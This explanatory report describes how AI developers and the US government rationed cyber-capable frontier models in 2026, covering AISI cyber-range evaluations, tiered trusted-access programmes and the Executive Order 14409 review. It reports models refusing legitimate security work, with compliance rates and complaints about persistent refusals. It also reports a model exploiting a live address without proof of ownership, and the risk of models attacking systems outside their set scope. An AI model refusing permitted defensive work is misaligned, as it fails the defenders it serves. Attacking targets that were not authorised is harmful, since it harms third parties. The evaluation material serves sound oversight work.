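# How Governments and AI Companies Distribute Frontier AI to Public Agencies, Allies and Critical Infrastructure Operators

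## What these playbooks are and why they exist

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best of these models became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, began giving some of them first, or only, to chosen defenders. These defenders include government agencies, security firms, software makers, allied states and critical infrastructure operators, which run essential services such as power, water, hospitals, banking or communications. The US government now helps decide who gets access first.

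In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the company and the White House were preparing a "playbook" for distributing frontier AI to federal, state and local governments, allies and infrastructure operators. Rozen's Reuters article of 5 May, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*, covered a LinkedIn post by Lehane and reported more narrowly that OpenAI had given the government early access to its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI and the White House do not appear to have published a joint text since, so readers have to piece together the playbook's contents from company plans, presidential orders and agency programmes.

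### Why one skill serves both attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about. Developers and intruders look for vulnerabilities in the same way. They read the code or probe the running program for a place where it mishandles input, guess what input would make it fail, then build that input and check that the failure leaks data or gives control. A developer can use the working exploit to prove that the bug is real and to test the repair, while an intruder can use it to break in. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* likewise says that efficient discovery of vulnerabilities by frontier models helps the people who write software but also lets malicious actors exploit systems faster and on a larger scale.

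The overlap between attack and defence extends beyond single flaws to whole networks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists system hardening, threat detection and automated response among the defensive uses of AI. To harden a network, defenders have to find the routes through it that an intruder would also look for.

A request for help with such work therefore seldom shows whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Refusing all such requests would keep a model from helping a gang attack a hospital, but it would also keep the model from helping the hospital's security team. OpenAI responds by judging the user as well as the request. Axios, in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), described two tracks: a widely available version with strong safeguards (trained refusals, automated filters and monitoring), and a permissive model, which refuses fewer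 security tasks, for vetted defenders.

Once someone has found a software flaw, defenders have much more work to do than attackers. They have to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, release it and wait for every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

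Even so, repair has sped up. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, on software makers fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project patching more than a thousand in a month. When Horne spoke in early November, officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation. But on 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses exploited was new, and the agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

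### The tests that made the case

US officials had their own company briefings and early access in the spring, so no single test explains the change in policy. The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a new Anthropic model's results on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, the model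 must steal credentials, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI retested a later version of Mythos Preview, alongside GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By the end of the year it needed a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps.

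| Model | Range | Complete solves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Constantin |
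| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

With only ten runs, the difference between three solves and six could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The result on Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial plants, is also more informative, because no model had finished it before. The April version had stalled in its ordinary IT sections.

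AISI said the spring ranges were easy because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that nobody yet knew how it would perform against good defences.

The December results remove part of that doubt, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error made the models' task easier at the start. Even so, the low cost is striking. By Constantin's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The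 NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

The institute has also tried to measure how quickly models are improving at hacking. It takes a set of narrower hacking tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can't show how much longer a task it could handle.

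Defenders' head start is the time between when they get a capability and when attackers get an equivalent one. A rough measure of it is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run them without the developer's control. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Theft or resale of access would shorten the head start.

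### OpenAI's action plan of April 2026

The fullest company version of a playbook is OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which appeared on 30 April. OpenAI reasons from the short head start. Advanced cyber capability will almost certainly spread worldwide, so what matters is whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors catch up. The company rejects unrestricted release, and it equally rejects confining the models to a small number of selected organisations. It names no rival there, but Anthropic had just launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a limited circle of partners. OpenAI calls its own middle course "controlled acceleration" and sets it out in five pillars:

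1. Democratising cyber defence. OpenAI will widen Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for giving vetted users stronger or less restricted models.
2. Coordinating across government and industry. This means a shared view of the threat, faster exchange of intelligence and a real-time coordination hub, which OpenAI suggests the government could lead.
3. Strengthening security around the models themselves, against theft, insiders and distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs).
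4. Preserving visibility and control after release. Users of more permissive models accept identity checks, legal attestations and closer monitoring, and OpenAI keeps the power to cut quotas, downgrade accounts or remove access.
5. Enabling users to protect themselves. OpenAI counts over 15 million messages a month asking ChatGPT whether something is a scam.

OpenAI lists the recipients under the heading of democratising defence. It plans to give government defenders at federal, state and local level their own access routes, for work ranging from national security missions to public health systems and benefits offices. In industry, it will prioritise firms whose work protects thousands or millions of others, such as cloud companies, security platforms and those that secure the software supply chain. Finance is the first sector it will prioritise as a whole. OpenAI promises only to expand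 access for allied democracies "over time".

Because many small hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities lack the capacity to run such a model, OpenAI intends to reach these organisations through security firms, sector bodies or public programmes that use it on their behalf. At an event nine days earlier, Axios reported, Lehane had given local water utilities as an example of who would gain access to advanced AI tools under the dual-track approach. A utility that gets a scan from a contractor benefits, but it depends on the contractor's priorities and has no model of its own to query.

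OpenAI sells these models, so it benefits from arguing for wide access. Its premise about diffusion still holds up, since AISI's open-weight figures also support it. The plan's commitments are vaguer, with no number of recipients, no price, no published test for who counts as trusted and no deadline firmer than "the coming days".

### The public bodies involved

Carrying out any such plan involves a crowd of agencies, most of them American.

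- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the Commerce Department and sometimes works with AISI.
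- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported Cairncross's warning against overregulating AI and call for deeper collaboration with industry.
- OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, oversees federal agencies' spending and sets rules for how they buy and use technology.
- The GSA, the General Services Administration, negotiates purchases for the whole federal government.
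- MS-ISAC, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a membership body through which state and local governments share warnings about cyberattacks.
- The Five Eyes are the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* lists them.

### Staged release before 2026

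Staged release means giving a model to successive groups of users, with checks between the stages, instead of to everyone at once. OpenAI tried an early form in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a small version in February, then larger ones, and the full model in November, while watching for misuse. OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published it. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface. The developer can then restrict what users do and cut them off later. The trusted access programmes of 2026 depend on this control. They also require a judgement about who each user is, which GPT-2's public stages did not.

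### From February to December 2026

The federal government's role in these decisions was never quite settled. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, ruled out mandatory federal licensing of new models. The same month, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced both models off the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos, met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

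In July, Axios reported that the administration had lifted restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official disputed that the government had approved the release, saying such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be true if a company feels unable to skip a voluntary review. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". By late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort across the whole of government. The earliest dates below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, and OpenAI itself announced the September agreement.

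| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI reveals Trusted Access for Cyber | Infosecurity Magazine |
| March | The administration labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refuses the military unrestricted access to its Claude models | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | AISI |
| 21 April | OpenAI briefs federal officials on GPT-5.4-Cyber; briefings for Five Eyes members start the same week | Axios |
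| 30 April | OpenAI publishes its action plan | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 5 May | Reuters reports the government's early access to GPT-5.5 | Rozen |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Axios |
| June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos and Fable | Axios |
| June | The Five Eyes warn that AI will transform cyber operations within months | Martin |
| 22 June | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5-Cyber | Axios |
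| 8 July | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will become available the next day | Axios |
| September | The GSA and OpenAI agree on free licences and half-price usage for federal agencies; OpenAI extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments | OpenAI |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | Martin |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results | AISI |

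## How AI companies sort applicants into levels of access

OpenAI's April plan promised stronger models to trusted defenders but gave no criteria for who qualified. The company's application forms, contract terms and help pages provide some. Applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme prove their identity, describe their work, accept legal undertakings and secure their accounts. OpenAI then decides which models each applicant may use and how readily those models will refuse requests, and it continues to monitor for misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, began by choosing the members of Project Glasswing itself, and only let security teams in general apply for its Mythos models in October 2026.

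### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

In April OpenAI divided its scheme into tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users who passed stricter checks got more powerful capabilities, and the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive model. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access for the newer GPT-5.5.

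OpenAI's default is GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get GPT-5.5 with trusted access, the same model with looser filters. It will review code for security, sort vulnerabilities by urgency, reverse-engineer malware, write rules for detecting attacks and check that patches work. The filters still block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and ways to hide in a network or maintain access to it. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing and red teaming, in which defenders attack a system to find its weak points. Even these users cannot get help with stealing credentials or writing malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

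OpenAI illustrated the differences between access levels with a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a toolkit that many websites use. When asked for a working exploit, default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When then asked to run the exploit against a live web address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it, took over OpenAI's test service and read back details of the machine.

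That last request contained a web address but no proof that the user owned it. Both models received the same request, so their answers differed because of OpenAI's prior judgement of the user. The company concedes that this judgement is incomplete. It wrote that wider access will require stronger confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

Under OpenAI's April plan, vetting, security commitments, monitoring and use-case requirements become stronger as the capabilities on offer become more powerful or permissive. At first, the levels differed mostly in what the model was allowed to do, since OpenAI did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Higher levels began to offer somewhat more capability as well in June, when OpenAI launched a full version that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software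 flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

### The levels in late 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red covers advanced offensive testing. Blue relaxes the automated filters that screen requests outside the model but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

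OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. OpenAI's own test doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Few of the requests resemble the code review and incident response that Blue is meant for, so its low score doesn't mean that level is useless.

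By the end of November, OpenAI listed these combinations:

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
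| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher using GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range, faces the same safeguards as any other customer. To get fewer refusals, the researcher has to use an older or smaller model.

OpenAI has restricted access further for GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that OpenAI is limiting it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This addresses the risk of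 the model straying onto systems nobody asked it to attack, which checks on users can't prevent.

### From application to approval

OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, businesses and governments. A business applies through an administrator of its account. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. The company then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It publishes no weights or minimum scores for these criteria, and a paid contract does not guarantee access.

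The last factor favours applicants who protect many other people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce and risky tool, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Two similar security firms could therefore get different answers without being able to tell why.

For individuals the process is more mechanical, and most of it concerns the security of the account. OpenAI has them follow these steps:

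1. Hold an eligible paid plan and be at least 18.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message.
3. Register at least two secure ways of signing in. One has to be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it.
4. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
5. Verify their identity.
6. Choose which physical key to use for Daybreak, then wait for the result.

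The identity check includes a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks run, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A criminal who could not pass the vetting might still trick an approved researcher into typing a password on a fake page, but a physical key gives that page nothing it can reuse. Existing members had until 1 September to comply, which OpenAI later extended to 1 October. The requirement also means that someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

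After approval, administrators still have to switch on the reduced refusals for chosen staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app each user also has to turn on a toggle. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts direct programmatic requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen credential is of little use from anywhere else.

### Undertakings, monitoring and withdrawal

The OpenAI contract terms in use in August limited an organisation to defensive, authorised work by its own staff. The organisation guaranteed that its application was true, and had to report any material change and tell OpenAI immediately if it suspected misuse of its credentials. It could not share or sell access without written consent. If misuse of its credentials led to a claim by a third party, the organisation would cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability. Government bodies were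 exempt where the law forbids them to accept such a clause.

Governments approved under a separate route had narrower terms. Their users had to support an approved government mission, a government environment, or infrastructure that the government had validated as protected. Contractors could use the access for that work but not for their own products or general corporate security. The terms also ruled out offensive operations, such as breaking into a foreign network.

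Such promises deter companies with money and a reputation to lose, but they would do little to stop a spy employed by an approved company. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its extra identification requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

To catch some of the misuse that gets past its real-time filters, OpenAI also reviews activity afterward and compares suspected misuse with threat intelligence, looking for known attackers and hijacked accounts. Some customers have projects with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI has agreed not to keep their data. To use GPT-6 Cyber in those projects, they must first set up a feature called Private Safety Processing. Evidently the company won't offer its strongest cyber model to even these customers without some form of safety check.

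OpenAI can take milder steps, such as blocking more kinds of request, adding friction to particular accounts or making users prove their identity again, before it resorts to the lower quotas, downgrades and removals in its April plan. These graduated steps matter because a sudden cut-off over a false alarm would badly hurt a security team in the middle of an incident. But the August terms let OpenAI go straight to suspension or termination, at its sole discretion and without a refund.

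Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or removes the last qualifying key can lose approval, and then has to verify and be reviewed again. In the autumn OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification process. After fixing it, the company withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply.

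Applicants have little recourse against a wrong decision. One wrote on OpenAI's community forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that the scheme had rejected them even though they had passed the check run by Persona, an identity verification firm. The applicant was told that staff could not override or explain the result, or offer a retry or an appeal. OpenAI has since allowed some people another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overturn a refusal or detail the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the checks harder to game, but it also prevents honest applicants from knowing what to fix.

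### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was not open to public sign-up in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; Apple; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Together, the two groups match the figure of about 50 participants in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' spring reports gave a lower figure of about 40, which probably includes only the second group.

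As a condition of membership, partners had to use the model for defence, by finding and fixing weaknesses in their own foundational systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

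Some of Anthropic's selection criteria can be inferred from its launch partners, which include makers of the operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services that most other organisations depend on. A repair to one of these products protects many people. In June, when it added another 150 members, Anthropic said it would next prioritise providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. IDM reported that new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic's April announcement did not include a scoring system, a minimum standard or a way for organisations to find out why they had been left out. Open-source maintainers, unlike other organisations, could apply through a separate programme.

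Opaque selection has commercial as well as security consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies' selective access as a new power centre in the industry, with competitive advantage now coming partly from access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, were launch partners and compete with security firms that were not. If Mythos Preview improved their products, Anthropic gave them an advantage over those competitors through a decision that outsiders could not check. In Anthropic's defence, it considered the model too dangerous to release and had little time to design an admissions process.

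Members could also lose access through no fault of their own. Red Hot Cyber reported that on 12 June Anthropic suspended every Glasswing partner's access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department's ban on foreign users came the same month.

### Anthropic's three tiers since October

Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos models and split the programme into three tiers, shown here as described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

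| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
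| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The early-October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, and they need no new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews new applicants to that tier in depth with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and say what they cannot do at the level below.

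Applicants must now provide quite specific evidence. An established testing firm seeking Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old business registration, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference with the sensitive parts removed. In-house teams must name their leader, give their approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test beforehand. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

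The security requirements also rise with each level. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and the replacement of API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the authentication must resist phishing and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, which is quicker than an inspection but gives much weaker assurance.

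Anthropic also said in October that it might turn away an organisation whose main business falls outside defence or whose activities it cannot confirm. The company considers the legal environment too, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

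For approved members, monitoring replaces some of the blocking that ordinary users face. Anthropic loosens the filters that would interrupt a security professional's work, but by default it keeps the data and has people review the flags that automated systems raise. A penetration tester can therefore finish a job that a filter would have stopped, and answer questions about it later. Some automatic blocks remain, and Anthropic says a few of them are mistaken. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. The weakness of monitoring is that an AI-driven attack can finish in hours, so a human reviewer may be too late to do more than close the account.

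This reliance on human review also limits where customers can use the programme. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its tier's user limit, it loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days.

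### How the two designs differ

OpenAI and Anthropic now both take applications, ask for identity documents, reserve their upper levels for organisations and keep the right to withdraw access. These similarities make it hard to sustain the contrast Axios drew in the spring between an open OpenAI and a restrictive Anthropic. Anthropic's selection was more opaque at first, but it now publishes the more detailed list of acceptable evidence. Price has also become less of a barrier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Glasswing members were due to pay for Mythos Preview.

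OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models for higher levels of access and gives Blue users fewer refusals only on selected general models, while Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but varies the safeguards and the number of users. An open-source maintainer with Defense Access can therefore use a Mythos model, though it will still block much offensive work.

The companies also have different rules for using their models on behalf of others, which matters to small organisations that rely on an intermediary. OpenAI confines Daybreak access to internal use and sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves each service or product individually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach by arguing that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model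 directly, so a tool that provides only a patch or an alert can safely reach more people. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the intermediary's own staff and systems are trustworthy, because they keep direct access to the model.

Google and Microsoft are launch partners in Glasswing and also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, where customers still need Anthropic's approval for the reduced safeguards. Google had also tried selective access on a small scale in April 2025, when it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, free to chosen organisations and researchers.

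The table below applies the rules of late 2026 to three hypothetical applicants. Entries marked "Inferred" are judgements about how a company would probably treat the applicant.

| Applicant | Company | What it must show | What it gets | What the company monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who maintains an open-source program | OpenAI | Government ID, age, paid plan, physical security key, defensive purpose | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models | Account security and signs of misuse |
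| The same volunteer | Anthropic | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie, paid plan, description of the work | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.2 | Retained data, with human review of automated flags |
| State security office | OpenAI | Defensive work for an approved government mission or environment | Daybreak Blue, or Red for a team that tests systems by attacking them (inferred) | Signs of misuse and work outside the approved mission (inferred) |
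| The same office | Anthropic | Legal identity and login controls; for a red team, also its leader, its size, evidence of skill and prior approval of each test | Defense Access for most staff, Red Team Access for testers (inferred) | Retained data, automated flags and, for the red team, the number of users |
| Large cloud company | OpenAI | Red approval, then separate approval and a verified security set-up for GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and probably GPT-6 Cyber (inferred) | Signs of misuse, with Private Safety Processing if it has zero data retention |
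| The same company | Anthropic | Nothing new for current models if it belonged to Glasswing; otherwise authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Specialized Access for up to 25 people | Retained data, unless exempt, and the number of users |

The cloud company faces the longest review, but it already has the certificates, managed devices and full-time security staff that the upper levels require. The volunteer cannot apply alone for either AI company's upper levels, even though they may maintain code that the cloud company runs on millions of machines.

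## Government review before release and the choice of first recipients

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own admission rules, but the US government now helps choose the first users of their strongest models. Anthropic reviews applicants to its top tier together with the government, and in June 2026 OpenAI cleared the first customers for GPT-5.6 with federal officials. The main basis for the government's role is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It set up a voluntary review in which the government tests a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners or the public.

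Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that infighting within the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation describes the final order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a framework for applying it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the lead. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, some commentators questioned the Treasury's leading role because neither AI nor cybersecurity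 is among its core competencies.

The test is a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold on it becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official would then set the threshold and apply it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

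If the benchmark were public, developers could train a model on its tasks, and foreign intelligence services could learn which skills worry the NSA most. But because it is secret, a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered and has to ask.

The framework is supposed to let developers do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
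2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure apply to this access.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners, meaning the organisations that will receive the model early.

The stated purposes of early access are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 3 contains no other criteria for choosing partners, and no rule for who prevails when a developer wants to include a customer and officials object. A separate section directs CISA to help states and small operators get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

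Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before release to trusted partners, but much of the press coverage misplaced it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, for example, described government access of up to 30 days before "broader release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the sequence correctly, and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. Public release comes later, and the order does not limit how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does. A developer could therefore give the government 30 days and its partners another 60, making the public wait three months, and still follow the order.

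The administration relies most on the final clause of section 3, which bars officials from reading anything in the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

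Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, or a hospital that officials left off the list of partners, can't rely on the order in court.

### Testing agreements before the order

Federal testing of unreleased models predates the order. In August 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI through its AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI the following year. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

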